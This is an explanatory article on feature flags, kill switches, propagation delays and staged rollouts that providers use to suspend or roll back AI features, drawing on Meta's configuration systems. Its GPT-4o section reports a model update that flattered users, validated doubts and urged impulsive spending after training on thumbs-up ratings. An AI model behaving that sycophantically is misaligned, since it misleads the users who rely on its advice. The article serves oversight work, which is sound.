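# Feature flags, staged rollouts and server-side switches for suspending AI features

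## What a feature flag is and how an AI product is put together

A feature flag, also called a feature toggle, is a condition in software whose value is set outside the code, so developers can change what the software does without releasing a new version. Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams (2019), in *Software Development with Feature Toggles*, trace the modern practice to 2009, when the photo site Flickr used flags to deploy new code continuously. Providers of AI products also use flags, which let them respond when a model misbehaves after launch. If a chat product's image generator produces images that break the provider's rules, the provider can turn it off and leave the chat, the accounts and the model running.

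### An if-statement with an outside value

In code, a flag is an if-statement. This one guards image generation in a chat product:

```
if flag_is_on("image_generation", user, default = off):
    return generate_image(prompt)
else:
    return "Image generation is unavailable at the moment."
```

Each time the program reaches the first line, it looks up the current value of `image_generation`. The user gets a picture if the value is on, or a short notice if it is off, and can carry on chatting after the notice. The value is usually stored in a file, a database or a dedicated configuration service. A developer can also write it directly into the code, but changing it then requires releasing new code, which is too slow for an emergency. Systems that need fast changes use remote configuration, in which a central store holds the flag values and delivers them to the running servers or apps. Propagation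 time is how long it takes for every running copy to apply a new value.

The lookup also includes `user` and `default`. `user` stands for what the system knows about the request. OpenFeature's *Glossary*, part of an open standard for flag software, calls this the "evaluation context". The facts that a flag rule can test are called targeting attributes, and they typically include account, plan and country. One rule can therefore turn a feature on for paying accounts in Canada and off for everyone else. `default` is the value the program uses if the lookup fails. Here it is off, so image generation would stop if the program could not read the flag. If it were on, image generation would keep running, and the operators could not use the flag to turn it off until the lookup worked again.

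Flags can also hold text or numbers. In *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chandratre and Datar (2026) examined 50 flags at the delivery company DoorDash, of which 41 were on/off flags, six held text and three held whole numbers. In an AI product, a text flag could hold the name of the model version that answers requests, and changing the text would move users to another version.

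Developers can use flags to divide a product into many separately controlled parts. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) describe rewriting Codex CLI, an AI coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and adding 30 capabilities, each behind a flag. These include web fetching, several kinds of memory and a voice mode. Another flag controls the "guardian", an automated check on the risk of what the agent is about to do. Because a flag can switch off a protection as easily as a feature, it matters who is allowed to change it. In this agent, flag values come from the build, the machine's settings, run-time options or defaults. These sources are all local, so none would let a remote provider change a flag for every user at once.

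### Deploying code and releasing a feature

Flags separate deployment from release, which once tended to happen together. In *Decoupling deployment from release* (2015), the software consultancy Thoughtworks uses "deployment" to mean putting changed code or infrastructure into service, and "release" to mean making a changed feature available to users. A company can deploy its image generator in March with the flag off and release it in May, perhaps to coincide with a marketing campaign.

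The same separation also lets a provider withdraw a feature from users while its code stays on the servers, which makes an emergency switch quick to use. But the flag must already be in the code when the trouble starts. Otherwise, the provider must deploy new code or use a switch that turns off more than it wanted.

Where the if-statement goes also matters. Martin Fowler's *Feature Flag* (2010) recommends guarding only the entry points to a new feature, such as the single link that leads to it. This is sensible for hiding unfinished work but weaker for stopping a harmful feature. Pete Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) points out that a feature hidden this way may still be live at a public address that users have no way to discover. An old copy of the app, or a script, could keep calling it. A switch meant to stop image generation therefore has to guard the function that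 makes the images, even if it also hides the button.

### Four kinds of toggle

Hodgson sorts toggles into four kinds by how long they stay in use and how often the decision changes, from once per software version to once per request. Later writers have largely kept these categories.

| Kind | What it is for | How long it lives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Hiding a feature that is unfinished or unannounced | A week or two, longer if a product decision is pending | Developers or product managers |
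| Experiment | Comparing versions across groups of users | Hours to weeks | Product staff |
| Ops | Disabling or degrading a feature when the live system is in trouble | Usually short, but a few stay almost indefinitely | The operators of the live system |
| Permissioning | Giving features to certain users, such as paying customers or internal testers | Often years | Usually whoever decides what each plan includes |

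Kill switches are long-lived ops flags that a company keeps for turning something off in an emergency. Hodgson's examples concern heavy traffic. One online retailer he advised kept toggles that could disable many non-critical parts of its purchasing pages, and used them just before launching a product in high demand. An AI provider can use kill switches to stop bad outputs, but they have to reach every server. Turning off a demanding feature on nine servers in ten gives the retailer most of the reduction in load it wanted, while a dangerous kind of output will continue on any server the switch misses.

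A flag's purpose can change over time. The image generator's flag might begin as a release toggle while developers build the feature, become an experiment toggle while the company measures whether people like it, and end as a kill switch. The code can stay the same, but the company should change who has permission to set the flag, since the staff who run experiments are probably not the ones on call at night.

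Companies turn these categories into rules. GitLab, which makes a platform for software developers, limits its flags to two, four or six months depending on type, except for ops flags, which have no limit. Staff must review each ops flag every 12 months, and each needs written instructions for when to use it. GitLab differs from Hodgson on permissioning, telling developers to build an ordinary setting if customers will need the choice for a long time.

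Many flags meant to be temporary outlive their purpose. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google Chrome in which 53% of release toggles lasted for more than ten releases. DoorDash has over 56,000 flags, and in May 2026 it counted 1,659 of them as stale, meaning roughly that nobody had modified them for 90 days but the code still referred to them. An operator looking for the right switch may have to search through many stale ones.

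### The layers a request passes through

In a hosted AI product, users reach a model over the internet. The model is one of several components, and the provider controls the software around it. For example, someone using a chat app might ask for a picture of a harbour.

The app, on a phone or in a browser, collects the user's text and sends it to the provider. Account and access checks then establish who is asking and what that account may use. For example, Anthropic limits one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organizations it has verified, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026.

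The request next reaches the orchestration layer, the provider's software that assembles prompts, routes requests, calls tools and applies filters. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how a request moves through Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The orchestrator there can add web search results to the prompt, send it to one or more language models, coordinate safety checks and log the exchange.

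Among other things, this layer adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product sends to the model with each conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic revises it from time to time. Chats with web search turned on use different versions from the published one. Turning off a tool may therefore require changing the prompt too, because the model could otherwise keep offering something it can no longer do.

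An input classifier, a separate model that labels incoming requests, can stop the request before the main model acts on it. If the request passes, the main model produces text, which may include an instruction to call a tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reference page lists text as that model's only output, and image generation, web search and running code as tools. The harbour picture would come from a separate image system, which the provider could disconnect and keep the chat running. Many tools return their results to the model, which may then call another tool. Wang and Sengupta's coding agent allows up to 50 such rounds by default.

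The last part is the output classifier, which checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at three points: a policy check before the request goes to the image model, a monitor on the text and images going in, and the same monitor on the finished picture. OpenAI tested these checks with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the first of the two image models it tested, 77.0% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that got through. Among prompts for sexual content, the checks blocked 89.1%. Ordinary users send far fewer such prompts, so the figures do not describe everyday traffic. But they suggest that for some kinds of content, the software around the image model provides most of the protection, and a flag that turned it off would remove that protection.

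Real products depart from this order. Copilot Chat runs its web search before it calls the model, and it runs safety checks throughout. A flag can still sit at any layer. A flag in the app can hide a button, and one at the access checks can refuse certain accounts. A flag in the orchestration layer can pick the model version, the system prompt or the list of available tools, and another flag can make a classifier stricter.

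None of these flags changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a given input. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights fixed for each named version, while the request router, the safety classifiers and some other software around the model can change. So a flag can keep a behaviour from reaching users, or send them to a different model, but the original model would still behave the same way for anyone who reached it by another route. For instance, Anthropic's revisions to its apps' system prompt do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude, so if Anthropic curbed some habit of the model by rewriting that prompt, those companies' products would not change.

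A provider can also train a model to be more adjustable after launch. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it trained the model so that it can be made to refuse more for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Because this training took place before launch, OpenAI can later treat a particular account more strictly without changing the weights again.

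### Suspension, rollback and recall

Discussions of "turning off" an AI system tend to run together several actions that differ in reach and in difficulty.

- Suspension makes a feature unavailable for a time while the product and the model stay online. Example: the provider turns off image generation on Friday and restores it the following week.
- Rollback returns to an earlier version of code, a prompt, a configuration or a model. Example: the provider puts back last month's system prompt after a new one makes the chatbot flatter people.
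- Disabling for some users leaves the feature on for the rest. Example: the provider turns off the editing of photographs for accounts in one country.
- Recall deals with copies that have already left the provider's servers. Example: the provider tries to get a faulty model removed from the phones that have downloaded it.

These are engineering senses, and statutes that speak of withdrawal or recall may define the words differently.

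Turning a flag off can suspend a feature or roll it back, depending on what the "else" branch contains. Hodgson recommends that "off" should mean the existing behaviour and "on" the new behaviour. If a new search method has replaced an old one, turning the flag off restores the old method, and users may hardly notice. The image generator had no predecessor, so turning its flag off leaves users without an image generator.

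Companies also use the word "suspend" for accounts, as OpenAI does with some users who keep misusing its image tools. Suspending an account stops one customer from using the service and doesn't affect anyone else.

### Server-side, client-side and on-device

Server-side means a decision or computation happens on the provider's servers. A server handles requests from many people, so it can evaluate a flag afresh for each request, using that person's details. Client-side means it happens in an app the user has installed or a web page open in their browser. The network there may be slow or missing, so many flag systems for apps fetch all the values when the app starts and store them, as OpenFeature's *Catering to the client-side* explains. Later lookups use the stored copy, which can be out of date.

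On-device describes a model that is stored on the user's phone or computer and runs there.

The switch and the model can be in different places. A chat app may use a client-side flag to show the image button while a model on the provider's servers generates the pictures. If the app's stored value is out of date and the button is still visible, the server can check a second flag and refuse the request. This second check may not be possible with an on-device model, which can answer without a connection and whose requests need not pass through the provider's access checks, orchestration layer or hosted classifiers. To suspend an on-device model, the app must already contain a switch, and the new value has to reach the phone.

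## How a server-side switch takes effect, and how fast

When a flag and the feature it controls are both on the provider's servers, a new value can take effect everywhere within seconds. Configerator, the remote configuration system at Facebook (now Meta), is an unusually well-documented example. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes the system, and two reviews with the same title, by acolyer (2015) and muratbuffalo (2016), quote its design and timings at length. Configerator is older than today's AI products, but a provider turning off an image generator faces the same task of getting one new value to a very large number of running servers.

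### From the operator's edit to the last server

An engineer who wanted to turn off a feature at Facebook in 2015 would have started by editing source code, because Facebook generated its configuration files from short programs. A compiler turned the program into the file that servers read. It also ran validators, checks that developers had written to catch impossible values, such as a percentage above 100. A colleague then reviewed the change just as they would a change to the product's code. If the change affected the parts of the site that users see, an automatic system also tested it in a sandbox, away from real users.

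The change then went through a canary test, in which some live servers used the new setting while software compared them with the rest. A test plan might start with 20 servers and then move to a cluster of thousands. The plan also listed the measurements to compare, such as whether people clicked on fewer links on pages from servers with the new setting.

If those servers stayed healthy, the change went into the shared repository that held Facebook's settings. A program called the Git Tailer watched the repository and passed each change to Zeus, a distribution system structured as a three-level tree. A leader at the top sent the change to observers, of which there could be hundreds, and they sent it to the servers connected to them. Every server ran a small program, the proxy, which received the new value and saved a copy on the server's disk.

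| Stage | Approximate time in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Canary test | 10 minutes |
| Committing the change to the repository | 5 seconds |
| Git Tailer fetching the change | 5 seconds |
| Distribution to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents | 4.5 seconds |

After the canary test, the change took about 14.5 seconds to reach every server. The test itself took roughly forty times as long. The breakdown has no figure for the colleague's review, which depends on how quickly somebody looks at the change.

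The new value takes effect the next time a server evaluates the flag. At Facebook, a tool called Gatekeeper, built on top of Configerator, evaluated flags to decide which features each user got. When somebody opened the site, Gatekeeper checked whether they met the conditions that engineers had set for a feature, such as the user's country or type of phone. It then turned the feature on for a chosen percentage of the users who met them. Setting that percentage to zero would turn the feature off for everyone, and a user might see it disappear between one page and the next. Facebook's servers made billions of these checks per second, which was possible because each server had its own copy of the settings and didn't need to query a central database.

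The local copy also kept the site running when parts of Configerator broke. If the proxy failed, applications read the value saved on disk, even if it was out of date. This is helpful for most settings, but with a kill switch, a server cut off from the distribution system would keep the feature on after someone turned it off.

Even when everything worked, the servers did not all change at the same moment. Muratbuffalo puts the spread at 5 to 10 seconds, and Facebook left it to developers to ensure that the old and new settings could coexist. During those seconds, one server could refuse a user's request for a picture, and another could grant it when the user tried again.

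### Safety checks that delay a switch

The ten-minute canary test protects against bad settings but delays good ones, including one that turns off something harmful. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer describes how this problem grew as the company added more tests. Each service that uses a setting can have its own canary test, and a single failure blocks the change. The tests run on live traffic, so they sometimes fail when the change is safe.

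In the engineer's hypothetical example, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing all three tests. Adding three more tests, one of them very unreliable, lowers the chance to 23%. If each attempt took ten minutes and had the same independent chance of success, an operator who kept retrying would need more than four attempts on average, or about 43 minutes. Removing the least reliable test raises the chance to 76% and cuts the average to about 13 minutes.

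Meta now finds unreliable tests by running them on changes to a setting that no program uses. These changes can't break anything, so any failure must be a false alarm, and Meta skips tests that fail too often. According to the engineer, Meta has since seen one large problem that a skipped test might have caught.

A company could also let its kill switches skip the canary test so that they take effect sooner. This is easier to justify for a switch that staff have tried before and that can only turn a feature off. Skipping the test is risky for settings in general, because a mistake would reach every server as fast as a correction.

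### More servers and larger files

A later post by Facebook explains that ZooKeeper, the open-source program underlying Zeus in the 2015 design, had become a bottleneck as the company reached millions of machines. ZooKeeper handled all changes one at a time, in strict order. When a popular setting changed, it also notified every server subscribed to that setting at once, and their requests for the new file could overwhelm it. Large files made this worse. Sending a 5-megabyte file to 2,000 servers through one machine's 10-gigabit connection takes at least 8 seconds, and Facebook found that frequent updates to such a file could take tens of seconds to arrive everywhere.

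Its replacement, Location-Aware Distribution (LAD), sends the notice that a file has changed separately from the file itself. A machine called the distributor arranges the servers that subscribe to the file in a tree. The notice travels down the tree, and each server then requests the contents from the one above it, so no machine sends the file to more than a few others. Facebook designed LAD to deliver changes in under 5 seconds and to handle files of up to 100 megabytes. One distributor could serve about 40,000 subscribers, compared with 2,500 under the old system.

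More recent figures suggest that updates have remained fast as their number has grown. In 2015 Facebook changed its settings thousands of times a day. According to *Meta’s Hyperscale Infrastructure* (2025), the company now makes more than 100,000 live changes a day across millions of servers. An update can reach millions of running programs within seconds, and they can change their behaviour without restarting.

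Changing code is slower than flipping a switch, even at Meta, which releases a new version of the code that handles its users' requests every three hours, on more than half a million servers.

A flag works only in programs that look it up, and large companies have many programs that they can't easily update. The programs that use Meta's most widely used key-value store, a type of database, run on more than a million machines owned by hundreds of teams, and the company says it "cannot change quickly" what is on them (Meta, 2026). So Meta sent their requests through a proxy, where it can decide which ones to admit. An AI provider can do the same by putting the check at a gateway in front of the model. The check then covers every product that has to go through the gateway, whether or not the product contains the right flag.

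### Polling and pushing

Configerator pushed new values to the servers. Many simpler systems use polling instead, where each server requests the current values at regular intervals. If a server polls every 60 seconds, it will receive a change within 60 seconds, and after 30 on average. But a provider trying to stop a harmful output has to wait for the last server to update. When thousands of servers poll at different moments, one of them will almost certainly have polled just before the change, so the propagation time is close to the full 60 seconds.

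Caches add to the delay. Suppose a shared proxy fetches new values every 30 seconds, and each server caches them for 60 seconds. In the worst case, the operator changes the setting just after the proxy polls, and a server fetches the old value just before the proxy polls again. The server then uses the old value for another 60 seconds, so the change takes 90 seconds to reach it. In general, the worst-case delay is the sum of the polling intervals and cache lifetimes between the central store and the code that reads the flag, plus the time messages take to travel.

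sysdesign-wiki's *Zalando — Scaling Beyond Limits* (2025) gives an example from the online fashion retailer Zalando. A proxy there polls every 3 seconds for changes to the rules that direct incoming traffic, and passes them on to the servers that need them. Those servers can't reliably get a change in less than 3 seconds, however often they ask the proxy. If the source of the rules fails, the proxy keeps serving the old ones, and then the polling interval no longer limits the delay.

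Operators could shorten the polling interval, but the number of requests rises in proportion. AIwire (2014) reported on a Facebook cluster in which 17,000 machines checked for new machine-level settings every fifteen minutes. Answering those requests, about 19 per second, used about 85% of the processing capacity of two servers. Polling every ten seconds would have meant 1,700 requests per second. A flag lookup takes less work, so the same hardware could handle more of them, but polling can still overload a system. Zalando's *Client-Side Load Balancing at a Million Requests Per Second* (2026) describes past incidents in which programs polled so often that they took down the control plane of Kubernetes, which manages the company's software across its machines.

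Facebook's paper gives two reasons for preferring pushing to polling. Many polls find nothing new, and each one has to list all the settings the server needs, which at Facebook could be tens of thousands. Polling is simpler, though, because the central system doesn't have to track what each server needs. Muratbuffalo found the case for pushing weak and saw no clear reason why Facebook couldn't have used polling. The case does seem weak for a small company with a few hundred servers and a short list of flags, since polling every few seconds would add little load.

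A system can also combine polling and pushing. LAD's distributor polls the central store for changes and then pushes them down the tree. An operator therefore can't judge how fast a switch takes effect from a system's being described as "push". The surest way to find out is to flip a harmless flag and measure how long it takes for the last server to apply the change.

### The time budget

Propagation is only one part of the time between the first harmful output and the last. A rough budget looks like this:

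harm before suspension = harm rate × share of users exposed × (detection + decision + propagation + draining)

The harm rate is the number of harmful outputs per minute when everyone has the feature. Detection is the time until somebody notices, and decision is the time until somebody with the authority to act does so. Draining is the time work already in progress takes to finish. In the formula, harm continues at a constant rate throughout, which slightly overstates the last term because the work in progress shrinks as it finishes.

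Suppose an image generator makes 20 harmful pictures a minute when it is on for everyone. Complaints reach the right team after six hours, and managers take an hour to decide. The flag change then takes 15 seconds to reach every server, and pictures already in the queue take another five minutes to finish. The first row of the table shows the result under these assumptions, and the other rows show what happens when one or more of them change.

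| Case | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Draining | Harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users complain, managers decide | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 8,505 |
| The same, with 15-minute polling | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 8,800 |
| The same as the first, with the feature on for 5% of users | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 425 |
| A monitor detects the problem and flips the switch | 2 minutes | none | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 145 |
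| The same, with 15-minute polling | 2 minutes | none | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 440 |

In the first case, propagation accounts for 5 of the 8,505 pictures, so an instantaneous switch would prevent only those five. Noticing the problem three hours sooner would prevent 3,600. Limiting the feature to 5% of users would prevent even more, though probably not as many as the table shows, because with fewer users it might take longer for anyone to complain.

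Propagation delay matters more when detection is fast. With an automatic monitor and a slow polling system, it accounts for 300 of the 440 pictures. A provider with good monitoring therefore has more reason to invest in a fast switch. The monitor must be reliable, because a false alarm would turn off a working feature without a person checking the alarm first.

Companies are also trying to shorten the time people need to respond. In Meta's podcast episode on configuration safety, *Trust but canary* (2026), the company reports using AI to reduce irrelevant alerts and to find the faulty change faster when something goes wrong. Both would help staff work out which of that day's 100,000 changes to undo.

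### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's handling of a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows these delays. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) collected examples from users, including one in which the model called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, and another in which it praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

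OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a reward for answers similar to those ChatGPT users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then passed most of its reviews. Automatic evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product across groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned from these ratings to please people would probably score well on them, so the A/B tests were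 a poor check for sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday, April 25. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the update on Friday, and less than ten minutes later a user complained of a "yes-man" persona, according to Briefly's *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*, a digest of news reports. One complaint is weak evidence about a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

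Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the wording before and after, which an outsider had extracted from ChatGPT. The change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison added in an update that OpenAI later confirmed the "vibe" instruction had not caused the trouble, although an OpenAI researcher's first comments had suggested it did. OpenAI also confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

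On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o in stages, a process that took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a Tuesday post in which Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would finish for paying users "hopefully later today". Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that everyone had the older version by late Tuesday.

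The faulty model was therefore fully in service for about two and a half days before the first fix, and some users had it for about four days. Detecting the problem and deciding what to do took more than half of those four days. The rollback took about a quarter, so replacing a model can take up much of the response time, even though flipping a flag does not. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. At that scale, a harm that affects one user in 100,000 affects 5,000 people.

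Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already had a section against sycophancy. The company responded by promising to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. These measures all aim to catch a problem while few or no users have the model.

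### Why a prompt changes faster than a model

OpenAI said it took around 24 hours over the rollback "to manage stability" and avoid causing new problems, but it did not describe the steps. The following reasons why the two fixes differed so much in speed are based on how large models are generally run, and how far each applied at OpenAI is inference.

A system prompt is perhaps 20 kilobytes of text, so changing it is much like changing a flag. The model's weights might be 25 million times as large, at 500 gigabytes. Copying them to one server at 10 gigabits per second takes nearly seven minutes, and the server must then load them into the memory of its AI chips. In 2015, Facebook was already sending machine-learning models of up to several gigabytes through a peer-to-peer system separate from the one it used for small data such as flags.

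Capacity is probably the larger constraint. A server can't answer users while it loads a model, and AI chips are too expensive for a provider to leave many idle. Suppose a provider can spare 5% of its servers at a time. For each batch, it has to let current conversations finish, load the old model, test it and watch how it behaves under real traffic. If this takes half an hour, the 20 batches will take ten hours. Switching more servers at once would leave too few to handle requests, and the product could slow down or fail.

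A provider can avoid most of this wait by keeping the previous model running on standby. Rolling back then only requires changing the flag that holds the name of the model version, and requests go to the old model within seconds. But the standby servers need enough capacity for all the traffic. This may be affordable for a short time after an update, when both versions are in use anyway, but doing it permanently would be very expensive for a product as large as ChatGPT.

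OpenAI has given a similar estimate for at least one later change. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it said the change could take up to a day to roll out, according to a notice that a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. OpenAI didn't say in the notice whether it had changed the prompt, the model or both, so the delay may have come from caution as much as from the technical process.

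Changing the system prompt is faster than rolling back the model, but less effective. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, described system prompts as too blunt to reliably steer subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. Rewriting the prompt reduced the flattery for a day or so while OpenAI restored a model less prone to it. A new prompt may not help with other faults, in which case the provider would have to either leave the faulty model in service during the rollback or suspend the product.

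### What continues after the switch

Some tasks will still be running after every server has the new value, because a server typically checks the flag only when a task starts. If a user requests a picture one second before the image generator's flag is turned off, the server will finish the picture. Most requests finish within seconds or minutes.

If the software reads the flag only once, when a conversation or voice call begins, a user who stays connected may keep the feature for hours after it is switched off. Checking the flag at each message avoids this. A provider can apply a new system prompt from the next message onwards, but the model also reads the earlier part of the conversation. In a long chat with the sycophantic GPT-4o, that would have included its own flattering answers, which might have led it to continue in the same tone. Starting a new chat would remove those answers from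 the model's context.

Turning off a feature flag may not stop jobs that are already queued. At Meta, the code that answers users can queue tasks, such as sending a confirmation email, for other servers to do later. An AI provider might generate long videos this way. If only the code that accepts requests checks the flag, turning the flag off blocks new requests, but the servers that make the videos will still work through the queue. Those servers also need to check the flag just before starting each job. The operator must also decide what to do with the waiting jobs, which will all run when the feature comes back on unless somebody deletes them.

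Draining takes much longer with AI agents, because they can work for hours on one task. Wang and Sengupta's coding agent has a default limit of 50 rounds, so if it checked the flag only at the beginning, it could run another 49 rounds after the switch was flipped. Suppose a provider's agents each run for four hours and start at evenly spread times. Letting them all finish would cause as much harm as two more hours of normal operation, far more than any propagation delay would cause. Checking the flag before every tool call reduces the wait to the length of one call.

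But stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. It may have moved only half of a customer's files, or booked a flight but not the hotel. A provider can let agents finish the current step and then save their progress, or block only the harmful tool and leave the others available so the agent can clean up. The right choice depends on whether the next step is more dangerous than an unfinished task. In either case, any program the agent has started on someone else's computer will keep running.

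Outputs also remain after the feature is switched off. Meta keeps copies of images at thousands of sites around the world so that they load quickly for people nearby. If an AI provider stores its pictures in a similar way, turning off the generator doesn't remove the copies, and anyone with the link can still open them. The provider has to delete them from the cache separately, which requires a record of which pictures the faulty feature made. It can't delete a picture that a user has downloaded or posted elsewhere. Likewise, restoring the old GPT-4o did not undo decisions people had already made on the flattering model's advice.

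## Releasing to a few users first: percentage rollouts, canaries and dark launches

A provider can also keep a faulty feature from reaching most people, and companies commonly do this in three ways. In a percentage rollout, they turn a feature on for a chosen share of users and raise the share in steps. In a canary release, they expose a small share of traffic to a change and compare it with the rest before going on, as in Facebook's canary tests of new settings. In a dark launch, they run new code on real traffic without showing users its results.

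| Practice | Who sees the result | What the provider learns | Effect of turning it down to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage rollout | A growing share of users | How people use the feature, and what goes wrong as more of them get it | Users lose the feature |
| Canary release | People whose requests reach the changed servers, often for only a few hours | Whether the change makes the service measurably worse | All traffic returns to the old version |
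| Dark launch | Only the provider's staff | Whether the system can handle the load, and what it would have produced | The test stops, and users notice nothing |

The practices overlap. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* treats the canary as the first phase of a rollout, before steps to 10%, 50% and 100%. Some developers also use "dark launching" differently. *How the Adoption of Feature Toggles Correlates with Branch Merges and Defects* (Prutchi, Campos Junior and Murta, 2021) applies the term to unfinished code deployed to live servers with its flag off. That code doesn't run, so developers can't use it to see how the feature would behave.

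All three practices need a setting that controls the share of users, servers or requests that get the new version. If the company keeps this setting after launch, it can reduce the share to zero in an emergency, but companies often remove it. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* recommends deleting the flag and the old code once a feature has fully shipped, which prevents stale flags from building up. However, a provider that may need to withdraw the feature should keep the flag as a kill switch.

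### How the software picks the users

Flag systems usually calculate whether a user has a new feature by using a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. A provider could instead store a list of everyone who has the feature, but for a product with 500 million users, a 10% rollout would need a list of 50 million names, and every server would need access to it.

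```
bucket = hash(flag_name + user_id) mod 10,000
feature is on if bucket < threshold
```

"Mod 10,000" means the remainder after dividing by 10,000, which is the last four digits of the number. This puts each user in one of 10,000 buckets, numbered 0 to 9,999, each holding about 0.01% of users. The threshold is the rollout percentage multiplied by 100.

Statsig, which makes software for feature flags and experiments, describes this method in *How Evaluation Works*, with SHA-256 as the hash function. OpenAI was already a customer when it announced its acquisition of the company in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, so it has probably assigned some of its own users this way.

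Suppose the hash for one user and the flag `image_generation` ends in 0437, which puts the user in bucket 437.

| Rollout | Threshold | Buckets that have the feature | The user in bucket 437 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0 to 99 | Off |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0 to 999 | On |
| 0% | 0 | None | Off |
| 10% again | 1,000 | 0 to 999 | On |

A user's bucket never changes, and raising the threshold only adds buckets, so people who got the feature early keep it as the share rises. The provider can therefore follow the same people for weeks. If the provider suspends the feature and later restores it to 10% of users, the people who got the faulty version will also be the first to get the repaired one.

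VanHaren, writing for Statsig, explains that a 30% rollout always uses the first 30% of buckets, but some of the company's experiments draw a different 30% each time because people's experience of one experiment could affect how they respond to the next.

The hash includes the flag name so that each flag sorts users differently. If it used only the user ID, people in the lowest buckets would get every new feature first. They would encounter far more faults than everyone else, and staff would struggle to tell which feature had caused a problem. With the flag name included, a user's chance of being in the first 1% for two particular flags is 1 in 10,000. Statsig gets the same effect by giving each rule a random string, called a salt. If a rule is deleted and replaced with a new one at the same percentage, a different set of people will get the feature.

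The choice of ID matters too. Cloudflare suggests a user ID for most features and an organization's ID when colleagues should all have the same version. A provider could also hash the ID of each request, but a user might then talk to the new model in one message and the old one in the next. Statsig treats an empty ID like any other, so a rollout based on account IDs would put all visitors who haven't logged in into one bucket. A 1% rollout would then reach all of these visitors or none.

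Setting a rollout to 0% may not turn the feature off for everyone. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the first rule gives a new checkout page to all enterprise customers, and the second gives it to 25% of everyone else. Reducing the second rule to zero would leave the enterprise customers with the new page. Statsig also applies exceptions for named users before any percentage, so internal testers might keep a feature that everyone else has lost. A kill switch needs to be checked before all of these rules.

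### Comparing a canary with the rest

The name "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of a service that gets a change the canary, and the rest the control. In its example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. Deploying that version everywhere would make 20% of all requests fail, while sending it 5% of traffic would make only 1% fail.

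The lower failure rate is better for users but harder to notice, since a 1% rate might have many causes. Staff therefore need to measure the canary and the control separately and compare them over the same period. If a company replaced everything on Monday and compared the results with the day before, it would be comparing a working day with a weekend.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the comparison. The tool making a change identifies the two groups of servers and the period to compare. The analysis service then fetches measurements for both groups and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashed significantly more often. It needs at least five minutes of data. If any check fails, the canary fails, and the tool can undo the change or alert a person.

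Google was using the service on hundreds of thousands of changes a day, and Davidovič and Beyer believe it had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. Both estimates come from the companies themselves, and prevented outages are hard to count. Davidovič and Beyer tried several ways of measuring the benefit and found most of them too inaccurate.

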